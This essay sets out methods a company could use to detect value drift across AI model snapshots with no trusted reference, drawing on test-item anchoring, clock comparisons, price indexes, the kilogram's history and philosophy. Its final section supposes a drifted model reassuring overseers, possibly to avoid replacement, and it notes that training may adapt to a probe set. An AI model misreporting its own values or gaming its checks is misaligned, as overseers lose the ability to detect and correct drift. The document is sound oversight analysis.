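Suppose the company no longer trusts any of its old versions as a reference. Nobody gathered evidence at the time that version one was sound, and the staff who picked the later candidates had already grown used to the model. The company can still give every surviving snapshot the same probe set under the same conditions, have one judge score the answers, and compare every pair of snapshots.

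The differences show which snapshots resemble one another and which stand apart, but not how far the whole group has moved. To see why, write each score as

score = sound level + drift

where the sound level is the score that a model with the intended values would get. Nobody knows that level. If it is three points higher than the company supposes, then every snapshot is three points further below it, and the scores are exactly the same. Subtracting one score from another cancels the sound level:

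score of A − score of B = drift of A − drift of B

The company can't detect a drift that all the snapshots share by comparing them, however many it has, because adding the same amount to every drift leaves the differences unchanged. Chen and colleagues could correct for stricter voters because they knew that the chatbots being judged were frozen. The company doesn't know that anything stayed fixed, so it has to make an assumption.

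Suppose five snapshots, A to E, score 90, 90, 90, 84 and 82. Three different assumptions give three different histories:

| Assumption | Sound level | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E hasn't drifted | 82 | +8 | +8 | +8 | +2 | 0 |
| The drifts average zero | 87.2 | +2.8 | +2.8 | +2.8 | −3.2 | −5.2 |
| The total drift, ignoring direction, is as small as possible | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −6 | −8 |

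These figures adapt an example about exam questions from Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*. All three rows fit the scores perfectly. Most people would prefer the last, which always puts the sound level at the median score. It is correct if more than half of the snapshots haven't drifted, but Wallin and Huang point out that the data alone can't justify either the second assumption or the third.

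Timekeeping laboratories assume that the errors of different clocks are unrelated. A method from price statistics makes a set of comparisons consistent with one another, but it isn't designed to identify which of the things compared is sound.

### Finding test questions that have kept their meaning

People who design exams and questionnaires have worked on this problem for decades. If girls do worse than boys on a mathematics question, the girls who took the test may know less mathematics, or the question may depend on knowing something else, such as the rules of football. A question shows *differential item functioning* (DIF) if people of equal ability from different groups have different chances of getting it right.

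For value drift, the two groups would be two snapshots. If the later one scores lower on honesty, it may be less honest, or it may understand some of the questions differently, perhaps because it has learned of a law that changes what an honest seller must disclose.

A common way to check for DIF uses the Rasch model, in which

log-odds of a correct answer = person's ability − question's difficulty

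Adding one to both the ability of everyone in a group and the difficulty of every question for that group doesn't change the probability of any answer. The designers therefore can't tell from the answers whether a group is less able or every question is harder for it. So they pick some *anchor items*, questions they assume are equally difficult for both groups. The anchors fix the scale, and the designers can then check the other questions against it.

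The choice of anchor can reverse the result. In *Anchor methods for DIF detection*, Kopf, Zeileis and Strobl (2013) used four politics questions from a quiz by the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, answered by 9,442 people who had finished school in Germany. They tested whether a question about who sets government policy worked differently for people schooled in the state of Hesse. The difference was well within chance when the anchor was a question about the voting system, but highly significant when the anchor was a question that asked people to find Hesse on a map.

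People from Hesse found the map question easier. Treating it as equally hard for everyone makes them look better informed about politics in general, so their ordinary results on the policy question look worse than expected. When Kopf and colleagues used all three other questions as anchors, the policy question still looked faulty because the map question was one of the three.

The designers need unchanged questions to build the scale, but they can't tell which questions are unchanged without it. Kopf and colleagues call this "a somewhat circular problem". Asking experts to pick the unchanged questions, or anchors, doesn't reliably solve it. The company has the same problem, with snapshots in place of questions.

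### How well the remedies work

The usual remedies use the answers themselves to choose anchors. Kopf, Zeileis and Strobl (2015), in *Anchor Selection Strategies for DIF Analysis*, compared seven ways of doing this on simulated tests, where they knew which questions had changed. Each test had 40 questions and two groups of 250 to 1,500 people. The researchers made 10%, 25% or 40% of the questions harder for one group, all by the same amount, and ran each setting 1,000 times.

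The simplest method tests each question with all the others as anchors. This works if the changes cancel out, with some questions favouring one group and some the other. When all the changes favoured the same group, the method wrongly flagged many unchanged questions. Collecting more answers didn't help, and with 40% of the questions changed, some of the methods produced more false alarms as the groups grew. A bad anchor shifts every comparison by a fixed amount, and a larger sample only makes that shift easier to detect. If a company uses a drifted snapshot as its reference, adding more questions likewise won't remove the error and can produce more false alarms.

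The best method for picking a short anchor compared every pair of questions and chose the four that agreed with the most others. It set the threshold for agreement using the question halfway down a preliminary ranking, assuming that at least half of the questions hadn't changed. When 40% of the questions had changed in one direction, its false alarms became rarer as the groups grew. In small and medium samples, it still did worse than anchors chosen with knowledge of which questions had changed.

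Even 40% isn't extreme, since Kopf and colleagues cite a study of translated questions that found DIF in 45% of them. But their earlier report found that the proportion of changed questions in an anchor matters more than whether it contains any. A reference made by pooling ten snapshots may therefore still work if one is bad, whereas a pool of two may not.

Strobl, Kopf and colleagues (2021), in *Anchor Point Selection*, took a different approach. They slide one group's difficulties past the other's and look for the position where a few questions differ a lot and the rest hardly at all. To measure this they borrowed the Gini index, which economists use to describe how unequally a country's income is distributed. For *m* distances ranked from smallest to largest, it is

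Gini = 2 × Σ(rank × distance) / (*m* × Σ distance) − (*m* + 1)/*m*

Suppose the company has five snapshots, of which the first two score 90 and the last three score 84. With 84 as the reference, the distances are 0, 0, 0, 6 and 6, and the index is 0.6. With 90 as the reference, they are 0, 0, 6, 6 and 6, and the index is 0.4. The method would choose 84 and flag the first two snapshots as outliers. If the third update made the model more flattering and the company mostly kept later versions, the last three snapshots are the ones that drifted.

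Strobl and colleagues simulated this situation too, by changing 60% of the questions by the same amount. Most of the methods treated the changed majority as the stable group. If the researchers had counted only the questions they altered as changed, the methods' false alarms would have risen steeply and they would have missed most of the real changes. But Strobl and colleagues argue that either group can equally well be treated as the stable one, since each is internally consistent and nothing in the answers shows which is the original. When they accepted either choice as correct, the methods performed about as well as before, and the Gini index found the largest number of changed questions.

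They therefore recommend publishing the index for every position, so that readers can see a second peak like the 0.4 above, and asking experts what distinguishes the two groups. Their method's best position always depends on a single question, which makes it more vulnerable to chance, and older methods performed better when the changes cancelled out.

Unlike exam questions, snapshots have dates, so if the two snapshots at 90 are the oldest, the company knows which group came first. It still doesn't know which group is sound, since the later versions may have corrected an old fault.

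Choosing anchors from the data also makes later significance tests unreliable. Wallin and Huang explain that the usual error rates don't hold if one tests the remaining questions as though the anchors had been chosen in advance. They add that finding a stable set of anchors doesn't show that those anchors are unchanged. *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items* presents a method that gives valid significance tests without known anchors. On a well-known personality questionnaire, the method flagged about ten questions on each of three scales as possibly working differently for men and women. Such methods still need some assumption to fix the measurement scale.

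These simulations involved hundreds of people in each group, whereas a snapshot is a single respondent that can answer many times. The company should treat the simulations as good evidence about which assumptions are dangerous, but it can't apply the methods unchanged.

### The three-cornered hat

Laboratories that build very accurate clocks often have no better clock to check them against. *A Method for Estimating the Frequency Stability of an Individual Oscillator* (Gray and Allan, 1974) describes how to estimate one clock's errors by comparing it with two others, even if both are worse. Engineers call this method the *three-cornered hat*.

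To use it on snapshots, imagine that each question has a sound answer that nobody can look up. Let A be the distance between snapshot A's score on a question and the sound score, and define B and C in the same way. Subtracting two snapshots' scores on the same question cancels the sound score and leaves A − B. The company can calculate the variance of this difference over all the questions. If the errors of different snapshots are unrelated, the variances add:

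var(A − B) = var(A) + var(B)

var(A − C) = var(A) + var(C)

var(B − C) = var(B) + var(C)

Adding the first two lines and subtracting the third leaves twice the variance of A, so

var(A) = ½ [var(A − B) + var(A − C) − var(B − C)]

If the three difference variances are 5, 10 and 13, then A has a variance of (5 + 10 − 13)/2 = 1. The same calculation gives 4 for B and 9 for C. The company has found that A's answers stay closest to the sound answers without knowing any of the sound answers.

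Variance measures only how much the errors differ from question to question. A snapshot that is exactly two points worse on every question has a variance of zero, so the company must look at the average differences as well. Randomness in a snapshot's answers also adds to its variance.

Everything depends on the errors being unrelated. Suppose B and C descend from the same version and inherited some of its faults, so that their errors have a covariance of 3. The true variances are still 1, 4 and 9, but B and C now differ less from each other:

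var(B − C) = 4 + 9 − 2 × 3 = 7

The other two differences remain 5 and 10. The method now returns 4 for A, 1 for B and 6 for C. Because B and C share a fault that A lacks, A, the steadiest snapshot, appears four times as variable as it is, and B appears to be the steadiest.

Lau, Pollarolo and Mena-Parra (2026), in *SimpleClock*, give the general rule, which for A is

estimate of var(A) = var(A) + cov(B, C) − cov(A, B) − cov(A, C)

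If the errors of every pair of the three snapshots have the same covariance, each estimate falls by that amount. The shared errors disappear from the results, just as a shared drift disappears from the differences in scores.

Sometimes the results show that something is wrong. If B and C had a covariance of 5 in this example, the estimate for B would be −1, which is impossible for a variance. *Noise Parameter Identification in Ensemble of Atomic Clocks* (2026) notes that versions of the method for larger groups of clocks can also give negative variances. It reports an argument that the usual explanations for them aren't plausible, and that one should accept that the clocks' errors are related. But a covariance of 3 produced three reasonable-looking figures, with no sign of a problem.

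### Why more snapshots may not help

A fourth snapshot can reveal the problem. Suppose D has a variance of 4 and shares nothing with the others. The company can now estimate A's variance using any two of the other snapshots. It gets 4 with B and C, but 1 with B and D or with C and D. The disagreement suggests that B and C have something in common.

If D descends from the same version as B and C, and also has a covariance of 3 with each of them, all three estimates for A are 4. The estimates for each of the others also agree, at 1 for B, 6 for C and 1 for D. The company's six comparisons of the four snapshots would be perfectly consistent, but the estimate for every snapshot would be wrong.

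Adding snapshots can't solve this. With *N* snapshots, the company has to find *N* variances and *N*(*N* − 1)/2 covariances from only *N*(*N* − 1)/2 differences. It is always *N* measurements short, so it has to assume something about the covariances.

The assumption that errors are unrelated is especially poor within one *lineage*, a line of snapshots each made from the one before. Suppose X, Y and Z are successive versions of a model. Y has all of X's errors plus some new ones with a variance of 2, and Z has all of Y's errors plus new ones with a variance of 3. If the new errors are unrelated to each other, the variance is 2 for the difference between X and Y, 3 for Y and Z, and 5 for X and Z. The three-cornered hat gives

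var(Y) = ½ (2 + 3 − 5) = 0

The middle snapshot therefore appears flawless, however badly flawed X was. The same happens with any three snapshots in such a line. A company that applied the method to versions one, eight and twenty might conclude that version eight was its best model, when it scored best only because it was in the middle.

People who have lived through the same events have this problem too. A journalist who wonders whether he has become more cynical could ask three colleagues from the same newsroom. If the job has made them all more cynical, he will seem normal to them, and a colleague who left ten years ago will seem naive.

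### Retraining separate branches

The company can get more independent evidence by going back to an early checkpoint, such as version two, and training two new copies from it separately. Each copy inherits everything up to version two but none of the later updates. The company can then apply the three-cornered hat to the two copies and version twenty to estimate how much each has drifted since version two. Any errors that version two already had will cancel out.

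For this to work, the branches need different training data, not just different random seeds. If both are trained on the same flawed examples, they are like B and C above, and the method will identify version twenty as the flawed one because it differs from them. Even different data may not be enough. Nghiem and colleagues found that several kinds of fine-tuning tended to move their models along a common axis, so branches could pick up similar errors from different data.

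Lau and colleagues faced a similar choice with three inexpensive clocks that correct themselves using signals from navigation satellites. The antennas stood on one roof in Toronto, so errors in the satellites' data or delays in the atmosphere could affect all three clocks alike and cancel out when the clocks were compared. To reduce these shared errors, they made two of the clocks ignore some satellites, so that the sets of satellites the clocks used overlapped by less than about 50%.

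This can expose errors that would otherwise cancel, but it also left each clock with less information. In the most precise mode, the number of satellites fell from about 12–15 to around eight. When the researchers let both clocks use all the satellites again, a standard measure of the clocks' instability relative to each other fell by 63%. They note that the restriction had changed several things at once, including the number of satellites, their positions in the sky and the errors the clocks shared. The higher instability under the restriction may therefore have come from worse clocks, newly exposed errors, or both.

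A retrained branch may disagree with version twenty because it was trained on a smaller or poorer dataset. The company should check that the branches have comparable abilities before it draws strong conclusions from their values. Lau and colleagues also say that finding errors common to all three clocks would require a separate comparison with an outside standard, which the company doesn't have for values.

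### Chained price indexes

Statistical offices have long compared many periods with no natural reference. To measure inflation over several years, they can compare the latest prices directly with the first, but shoppers' habits and the goods on sale may have changed a lot by then. They can also calculate the ratio of each month's prices to the previous month's and multiply the ratios. The result, a *chained index*, can drift, showing a net change even when prices have returned to where they started.

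Suppose a shop sells only coffee and rice, and rice always costs €10 a bag and sells ten bags a month. Coffee goes on sale in February, customers stock up, and in March they still have plenty at home:

| | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of coffee | €10 | €5 | €10 |
| Bags of coffee sold | 10 | 50 | 5 |

The Fisher index, a standard formula, compares two months twice, once with each month's quantities, and takes the geometric mean of the two results. From January to February, prices change by a factor of 0.75 with January's quantities and 0.583 with February's, so the index is 0.661. From February to March the two factors are 1.714 and 1.2, and the index is 1.434. Multiplying the monthly results gives

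0.661 × 1.434 = 0.949

The chain shows a 5% fall since January, although every price is back where it started. If the shop repeated this pattern every three months, the chain would show a 19% fall by the end of the year. A direct comparison of January and March correctly shows no change.

The *GEKS* method reduces this problem by using every month as a base. Its name comes from the initials of Gini (whose inequality index appeared above), Eltetö, Köves and Szulc. *Scanner data in inflation measurement* (2020) defines it as an unweighted geometric mean. To compare January with March, one goes from January to each possible base and from there to March:

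- with January as the base, the result is 1;
- with February as the base, it is 0.949;
- with March as the base, it is 1.

The geometric mean is 0.983, so the false fall shrinks from 5% to under 2%. The results are also *transitive*, meaning the change from January to February multiplied by the change from February to March always equals the change from January to March. *Reliability of Ideal Indexes* (2022) calls transitivity a requirement of internal consistency when comparing three or more periods or places. Statisticians recommend GEKS for comparing prices between countries, and some have suggested it for comparisons over time.

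New data can change old results. GEKS gives 0.661 for February when only January and February are available, but 0.673 once March's data is added. *Tests for price indices in a dynamic item universe* (2018) shows that the published series isn't transitive, because each month's figure uses only the months up to then.

### What carries over to snapshots

If the company scores every snapshot on the same questions, it doesn't need GEKS, because differences between scores are already transitive. The change from version one to version eight plus the change from eight to twenty always equals the change from one to twenty.

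Side-by-side judgments, however, can be inconsistent. Suppose a judge prefers version eight to version one by 4 points and version twenty to version eight by 3. Those steps add up to 7, but the judge prefers version twenty to version one by only 1 when comparing them directly. This can happen if the judge notices tone when comparing some pairs and accuracy when comparing others. GEKS, using ordinary averages because these are differences rather than ratios, gives (1 + 7 + 1)/3 = 3. The company should read the answers before using that figure, since such a large disagreement suggests that "better" meant different things in different comparisons.

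The method also requires that reversing a comparison reverses the result. *Scanner data in inflation measurement* states this condition for prices. KL divergence doesn't meet it, because its size depends on which model comes first, so the company can't put a table of KL divergences directly through GEKS.

The larger difference is in purpose. A statistician wants to know how much prices changed and doesn't need to decide which month had the right ones. GEKS can't help the company with its question, which is whether any of its snapshots has the right values.

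Averaging over every base can make a bad reference look impartial. With ordinary scores, it amounts to comparing each snapshot with the average of all the snapshots, which is the second assumption in the table of five snapshots. If the company saved one version from before a harmful update and nine from after it, the average will be close to the harmful versions.

### A procedure for the company

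Suppose the company has five versions of its model from the main line, and has also trained branches P and Q separately from version two. Their scores for resisting flattery are 90 for version one, 84 for versions five and eight, 83 for version twelve, 80 for version twenty, 89 for P and 91 for Q. The company starts by building a matrix of differences, subtracting each column's score from each row's:

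| | v1 | P | Q | v5 | v8 | v12 | v20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **v1** | 0 | 1 | −1 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| **P** | −1 | 0 | −2 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| **Q** | 1 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 11 |
| **v5** | −6 | −5 | −7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| **v8** | −6 | −5 | −7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| **v12** | −7 | −6 | −8 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| **v20** | −10 | −9 | −11 | −4 | −4 | −3 | 0 |

Next it looks for clusters. Version one and the two branches are within 2 points of each other. Versions five, eight and twelve are within 1 point of each other and at least 5 points below the first group. Version twenty is lower still. The company should check that the gaps are larger than chance would produce across 21 pairs, and that the clusters don't simply reflect ability or answering style. It should also build a separate matrix for each trait, since the snapshots may group differently for honesty than for flattery.

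The company then drops one snapshot at a time to see whether the result depends on any one of them. The median score of the other six snapshots is 86.5, and version twenty scores 6.5 points lower. Without any one of version one, P or Q, the median falls to 84 and the gap to 4. Without any one of versions five, eight or twelve, the median rises to 89 and the gap to 9. The gap can more than double depending on which snapshot is dropped, so the company shouldn't report it as a single number.

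Using the average instead of the median would hide this. The gap would stay between 6.0 and 7.6 points whichever snapshot the company dropped, but only because the average, about 87, falls between the two clusters, far from any snapshot's score.

Reporting the range across all the references is more informative. Version twenty scores between 3 and 11 points lower than each of the other snapshots, so the change is a fall whichever one is the reference, though the smallest difference could be due to chance. If the score had risen against some references and fallen against others, the company would have had to say that it couldn't tell which way the model had moved.

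Finally, the company should count lineages instead of snapshots. Four of the seven snapshots score 84 or less, so a majority vote would treat the lower level as normal and the other three, the first version and both branches, as exceptions. But those four all come from one line and inherited the effects of whatever happened before version five. If the company had saved every version since then, the vote would have been sixteen to three, with no more independent evidence. The company should also repeat the previous test, dropping a whole lineage at a time, because removing one of sixteen near-identical versions would change almost nothing.

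Of the three lines of descent that continued from version two, two stayed near 90 and one, the main line, fell. This suggests that something in the main line's later training made the model more flattering, and the search for the cause should start between versions two and five. Version one doesn't count as a fourth line, since all three descend from it. If version one was already too flattering, every snapshot in the matrix may have the same fault.

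## What to do when every reference may itself have drifted

If version one may already have been too flattering, the company could check it against an older snapshot, such as the model after supervised fine-tuning. But that comparison is useful only if the older model's own values were sound. To establish that, the company would have to go back to the pretrained model, and then to the checkpoints before it. This regress ends without reaching a useful reference, because training starts from random numbers, which have no values, and even the finished pretrained model will continue a swindler's letter as readily as a sermon. Similarly, a woman who checks her views at fifty against her views at thirty, and those against her views at twenty, eventually reaches a child who had no settled views.

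### What the company gains by going back

Older snapshots do have one advantage. Suppose each update has a 2% chance of causing some drift, independently of the others. Then

chance of some drift after *n* updates = 1 − 0.98^*n*

The risk of drift is 18% after ten updates and 45% after thirty. The version after the tenth update is therefore the safer reference, provided the company trusts the model it started with.

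If the first version was bad, going back to it could make matters worse, because later updates may have repaired it. Suppose each update has a 2% chance of spoiling a sound model and a 10% chance of repairing an unsound one. If the first version had a 50% chance of being sound, the chance rises to 74% after ten updates and 81% after twenty. If the first version was certainly sound, the chance falls to 88% and then 85%. With more updates, both figures approach 0.10/(0.10 + 0.02), or 83%. At these rates, the oldest snapshot is the best choice only if its chance of being sound was above 83%. The company needs evidence about that version, beyond its age, to believe that it was.

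### An alarm that starts from a misaligned model

Nghiem and colleagues calibrated their seven-trait alarm on runs that began with clean models, then tested it on nine runs that began with misaligned ones. The alarm never went off, and it missed every dangerous checkpoint at every threshold they tried, from 5% to 30% misaligned answers. This is probably because the alarm measures change from the starting model, and a model that starts out misaligned can be dangerous without changing.

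Recalibrating the alarm gave these results:

| Threshold | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints falsely flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0% | 100% |
| 17% | 6% | 80% |
| 19% | 19% | 53% |
| 22% | 21% | 10% |
| 25% | 37% | 7% |
| 30% | 100% | 0% |

The threshold that best balanced misses against false alarms was around 22%, but even that is doubtful because there were only nine runs. The 95% interval was 0% to 53% for the miss rate and 2% to 31% for the false alarm rate. The threshold also determines which checkpoints count as dangerous. At 22%, a model that gives one misaligned answer in five counts as safe, whereas the main experiment's threshold was 6%.

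The researchers knew that these models were misaligned because GPT-4o had scored their answers directly. In the main experiment, they also had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash grade the answers from 36 runs, and it sorted the runs into dangerous and safe exactly as GPT-4o had. Neither judge needed a clean snapshot, but anyone relying on their scores has to trust the standards they applied.

### Stopping at one favoured reference

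Eventually the company has to trust something it hasn't checked against a predecessor. The simplest choice is a single favoured snapshot, and the history of the kilogram shows both how well this can work and how it can fail.

From 1889 to 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of one platinum-iridium cylinder, which the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) kept outside Paris. Laboratories traced their weights back to it through a chain of copies. The advantages were that everyone agreed on the reference and that scientists could compare two similar pieces of metal very precisely. Nobody had to ask whether the cylinder's mass was right, since any mass would do as long as everyone used the same one.

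The cylinder that defined the kilogram had a mass of exactly one kilogram by definition, even if it gained or lost matter. *Kilogram*, an account by the US measurement institute NIST, reports that most of the official copies became heavier relative to the cylinder over about a century, by an average of around 50 micrograms (millionths of a gram). The copies could have gained mass, the cylinder could have lost it, or both, and NIST considers both most likely. As Scientific American noted, comparing them could not show which had changed.

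A company that defines honesty as whatever version one would do is in the same position. It gets a clear reference, which is valuable in a contract or a lawsuit, but it has no way to discover that version one was dishonest.

### References that change together

The company could instead trust what most of its references agree on. If several copies of the kilogram had changed for unrelated reasons, they would be unlikely to have all changed by the same amount, so if they all shifted equally relative to the cylinder, that would suggest the cylinder had changed. But the copies were made of the same alloy and had spent decades under similar conditions, so they could have drifted together.

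In 2014 the BIPM washed the international prototype of the kilogram and its six official copies. *Calibration campaign against the international prototype of the kilogram* (2015) reports that this removed an average of 15 micrograms from each, with little variation. They had all gathered dirt at about the same rate, so weighing them against one another beforehand would have revealed almost none of it. After cleaning, the copies' masses relative to the prototype had changed by an average of only 1 microgram since the previous check, so the earlier divergence had not continued.

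For two decades, BIPM staff compared their working standards, the cylinders used for everyday calibrations, with one another and used the ones that seemed steadiest to correct the ones that had moved most. They put the uncertainty at 7 micrograms, but the error turned out to be 35. De Mirandés (2016), in *Analysis of BIPM mass data focusing on the period 2010-2016*, modelled the changes as wear. One of the models gave every standard the same rate of wear on a given weighing machine, so the standards would continue to agree with one another as they wore.

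Another cylinder had sat unused at the French Academy of Sciences since the previous check, and after washing it had changed by only 1 microgram. The BIPM now uses some of its standards much less than others, so that wear from handling shows up as a difference between them.

The company can do the same with its probe set. It could ask one set of honesty questions after every update and a similar set only once a year. If the model scores higher on the first set and the gap grows over time, its training has probably adapted to the test.

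### A check from outside the lineage

In 2019 the world's measurement institutes stopped defining the kilogram by the cylinder and instead fixed the value of the Planck constant, which relates a photon's energy to its frequency. Unlike the cylinder, a constant of nature can't gather dirt or wear down. Laboratories now work out masses from the fixed value. A Kibble balance does this by comparing an object's weight with an electromagnetic force that depends on the constant. Another method adds up the masses of all the atoms in a nearly perfect silicon sphere.

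The experiments that connect the kilogram's definition to actual weights can still go wrong. BIPM's *Guide to the Consensus Value of the kilogram* (2025) explains that some of them disagreed by more than their stated uncertainties, so laboratories base their calibrations on an average rather than on any single experiment. The current average took effect on 1 March 2026, and it lowered masses traced to the metal cylinder that once defined the kilogram by 12 micrograms. According to BIPM's *Third Consensus Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented*, ten institutes took part in the latest comparison, seven using balances and three using silicon spheres.

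This average also relies on agreement, but between methods that work differently. A flaw in a silicon sphere won't affect a Kibble balance, so the two are less likely to share an error than two cylinders from the same workshop.

An outside check can also be less precise. The BIPM gives a typical calibration uncertainty of 5 micrograms relative to the old cylinder and 21 micrograms relative to the new average. But the more precise comparison could never show whether the cylinder itself had changed. A company may face a similar choice between a sensitive comparison with version one and a rougher test that doesn't depend on any of its models.

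### Whether values have a constant

Some aspects of values can be checked against something nearly constant. Whether a statement is true doesn't depend on which version of a model made it, so the company can check many answers about honesty against the facts. It can also spot a logical contradiction without an old snapshot, such as a model saying that it both approves and opposes the same action. Basic human needs are fairly stable too, since hunger and pain were bad for people in 1889 and still are.

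None of these settles how much honesty should count when the truth would hurt someone. A well-informed and perfectly consistent agent could give honesty almost no weight. Philosophers who believe in moral facts would say there is a right answer whatever anyone thinks. If so, there is a fixed standard for values, but nobody has an independent way to measure against it. People discover moral facts, if they can at all, by using their moral judgment, which may be what has drifted. A written statement of principles keeps the same words, but later readers have to decide what those words require.

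Stability is also not enough for values, because a person can be equally cruel all her life. Continuity was enough for redefining the kilogram because the scientists who fixed the value of the Planck constant wanted the new unit to match the old one.

### Starting from present standards

People have to rely on their current judgment when they have no fixed outside reference. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, defends doing so in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008). He points out that he can only use his own brain to decide whether to trust it. Even if he handed the question to a computer program, he would be relying on his own decision to trust the program. He concludes that people should keep questioning everything, including their own principles, using their present minds as fully as they can.

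Someone can use a principle while examining it and drop it if it fails by her own standards, so relying on an assumption doesn't mean declaring it beyond question. Yudkowsky's example is people who lose their religion. While they still believe, they notice that prayers go unanswered or that the story doesn't make sense on its own terms. They don't have to set aside all their beliefs first.

Philosophers use a similar method in ethics, called *reflective equilibrium*. They compare general principles with judgments about particular cases and revise whichever seems less secure until the two fit together. The woman who cut her giving from half her income to a tenth might believe that a stranger's need matters as much as a neighbour's, and then notice that she would never refuse a starving neighbour. If she can't reconcile these views with what she gives, she has a reason to doubt her decision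 without treating her younger self as an authority.

A mind can also be coherent and wrong. Yudkowsky imagines creatures who believe that the more often something happens, the less likely it is to happen again. When someone asks why they keep using a rule that always fails, they reply that it has never worked before. He also considers the objection that most randomly assembled minds, left to become consistent, would end up mistaken. He answers that natural selection produced human brains and would quickly have eliminated any that reasoned so badly.

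That answer is more convincing for reasoning than for values. An animal that can't learn from experience won't live long, but a selfish or cruel one may do well. Training also selects for language models whose answers score highly. If the raters enjoy flattery, training may produce a model that flatters its users and has consistent principles in favour of doing so.

Yudkowsky's discussion of the Bible suggests a limit on how far to trust self-approval. If someone believes the Bible because it claims to be reliable, then any evidence against its reliability also casts doubt on that claim. Similarly, when version twenty scores ten points below version one on resisting flattery, the company has equally good reason to doubt version twenty's values and its claim that they are fine.

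### Whether an earlier self has authority of its own

All these approaches treat an earlier self as evidence. The earlier self might also have a claim on the later one, just as someone who has been promised something has a claim on the person who promised it.

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates in a few years. He wants to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he makes her promise never to agree, even if he asks her to. Futility Closet's *Persons and Promises* (2016) reproduces the passage, in which he tells her to regard the man who asks as only "his corrupted later self". His ideals do fade, and his wife has to decide whether to listen to his earlier self or his later one.

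Parfit's view of personal identity also weakens the young man's claim, even though his wife seems bound by her promise because only he could have released her from it. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, argued that the psychological connections between earlier and later selves come in degrees, and that a past commitment is less binding when they are weak. So the more the nobleman has changed, the less his youthful ideals bind him. His wife may still be bound, because she made the promise herself and may not have changed much. *Parfit and the Russians* (1989) argues that the case is more complex than Parfit thought and that it might be hard to live by his view.

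The example is also persuasive partly because the young man is generous. Suppose he had despised the peasants and made his wife promise never to let him give them anything. If he became kinder with age, few people would want her to hold him to his earlier wishes. This suggests that readers side with the young socialist partly because they approve of his ideals, and not just because that self came first. His socialism may also have been a recent change from what he believed at fifteen.

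Doctors face a real version of the problem with advance directives, the instructions people leave for their medical care in case they can no longer decide for themselves. Ronald Dworkin's best-known example is Margo, who has advanced dementia and, as Shelton and Geppert describe her, spends hours happily looking at the same magazines. Suppose she once asked doctors not to treat her if she ever reached this state, and she now has pneumonia.

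Dworkin thought Margo's earlier wishes should prevail. He distinguished experiential interests, which concern how life feels in the moment, from critical interests, which concern living by one's values. *Consent for others* explains that events can still satisfy a critical interest when the person is no longer aware of it. On this view, treating Margo would force her into an ending that she had rejected for her life as a whole.

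Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, disagrees. In *Advance Care Planning* she argues that people often lack the information to make such choices and are bad at predicting what life with dementia will be like. *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018) adds that families and doctors should consider how each option would affect the patient now and reject those that would cause her pain or distress.

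Dresser's point about prediction applies to healthy people too. A woman of twenty who vows to give away half her income doesn't know what she will have to give up to keep the vow at thirty. If she abandons it then after long thought, Dworkin's argument gives less support to her younger self, because it concerns people who can no longer make a considered decision. It doesn't support using a model's first version much either, since later versions are usually more capable.

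In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), Richard Pettigrew proposes giving weight to every self. He treats a person as a collective of past, present and future selves, with the present self deciding for them all. He thinks future selves should count because they will live with the decision, and past selves should count if they made sacrifices that benefited the present one.

Pettigrew doesn't believe that these duties determine exact weights, and the result can depend heavily on which weights are used. Suppose the woman took a weighted average of her earlier and present views about giving. She would give 18% of her income if her twenty-year-old self had 20% of the weight, and 26% if it had 40%. Her present self has to choose the weights, so any drift in her values can affect how much weight she gives her earlier self.

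The first version of a model made no obvious sacrifice for the twentieth. If the company has a duty to preserve the first version's values, that duty more plausibly comes from what it told customers when it sold them the model. Those customers can hold the company to what it said, or agree to a change.

Others see little reason to resist changes in values. They argue that people's present values came from their upbringing and circumstances, and so deserve no special protection from new circumstances. But every value has causes, so this can't show which ones are worth keeping. A better argument is that later selves have usually learned more. Someone who loses a prejudice after meeting the people it was about can explain the change, perhaps in terms her earlier self would have accepted, while someone who becomes callous after a head injury can't.

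The company can try something similar by showing the saved copy of version one the reasons version twenty gives for its answers. If version one accepts those reasons by its own standards, the change looks more like learning. This is only moderate evidence, because version twenty may simply be better at persuasion.

### What to do after an alarm

If version twenty's score sets off the alarm and the company still can't tell which reference is sound, it can pause, restore an older version, accept the change or refer the decision to someone else.

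A pause is usually the easiest choice to defend because the company can reverse it. But if the company stops training and leaves version twenty in service, customers will still be using the suspect model. The company should decide whether to withdraw that version as well, and what it needs to find out before it resumes training.

Restoring version one makes sense if the new behaviour is doing harm now and version one worked acceptably in practice. But it also brings back version one's weaker abilities and any old faults, and the problem will return if the company trains the next update on the same bad data. The company should keep version twenty's weights in case the older model turns out to be the faulty one. People can't restore themselves this way, though someone who thinks her job has made her callous can leave it and see whether she changes back.

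Sometimes the company should accept the change, for example if it set out to make the model refuse fewer harmless requests and succeeded. It should record its reasons and ask whether they would have convinced the people who approved version one. The company can accept version twenty without making that version the new reference.

The response to the error in the working standards for the kilogram is a useful model. The BIPM committed to updating the calibration certificates it had issued for one-kilogram standards from 2003 to 2013. In CIPM (2015), the committee that supervises the BIPM asked national institutes to use the corrected values in future and to consider whether their own customers needed to know. The committee decided not to correct the published results of earlier international comparisons. A company that finds a fault in versions five to twenty could likewise tell the customers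 who used them and leave its original test reports unchanged.

### Whose verdict to trust

After an alarm, the company may be tempted to ask version twenty whether its values are still good. Suppose a sound model would approve of its own values 95% of the time and a drifted one 90% of the time. If the company considers the two equally likely, the model's approval raises the chance that it is sound to

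0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) = 51%

Disapproval would be more informative. A drifted model would disapprove of itself 10% of the time and a sound one 5%, so the chance of drift would rise from 50% to 67%. The company should therefore take self-criticism seriously but give little weight to reassurance. It may have to discount reassurance further if the model can tell that admitting a change would lead to its replacement. The staff who approved the last twenty updates are also poorly placed to judge.

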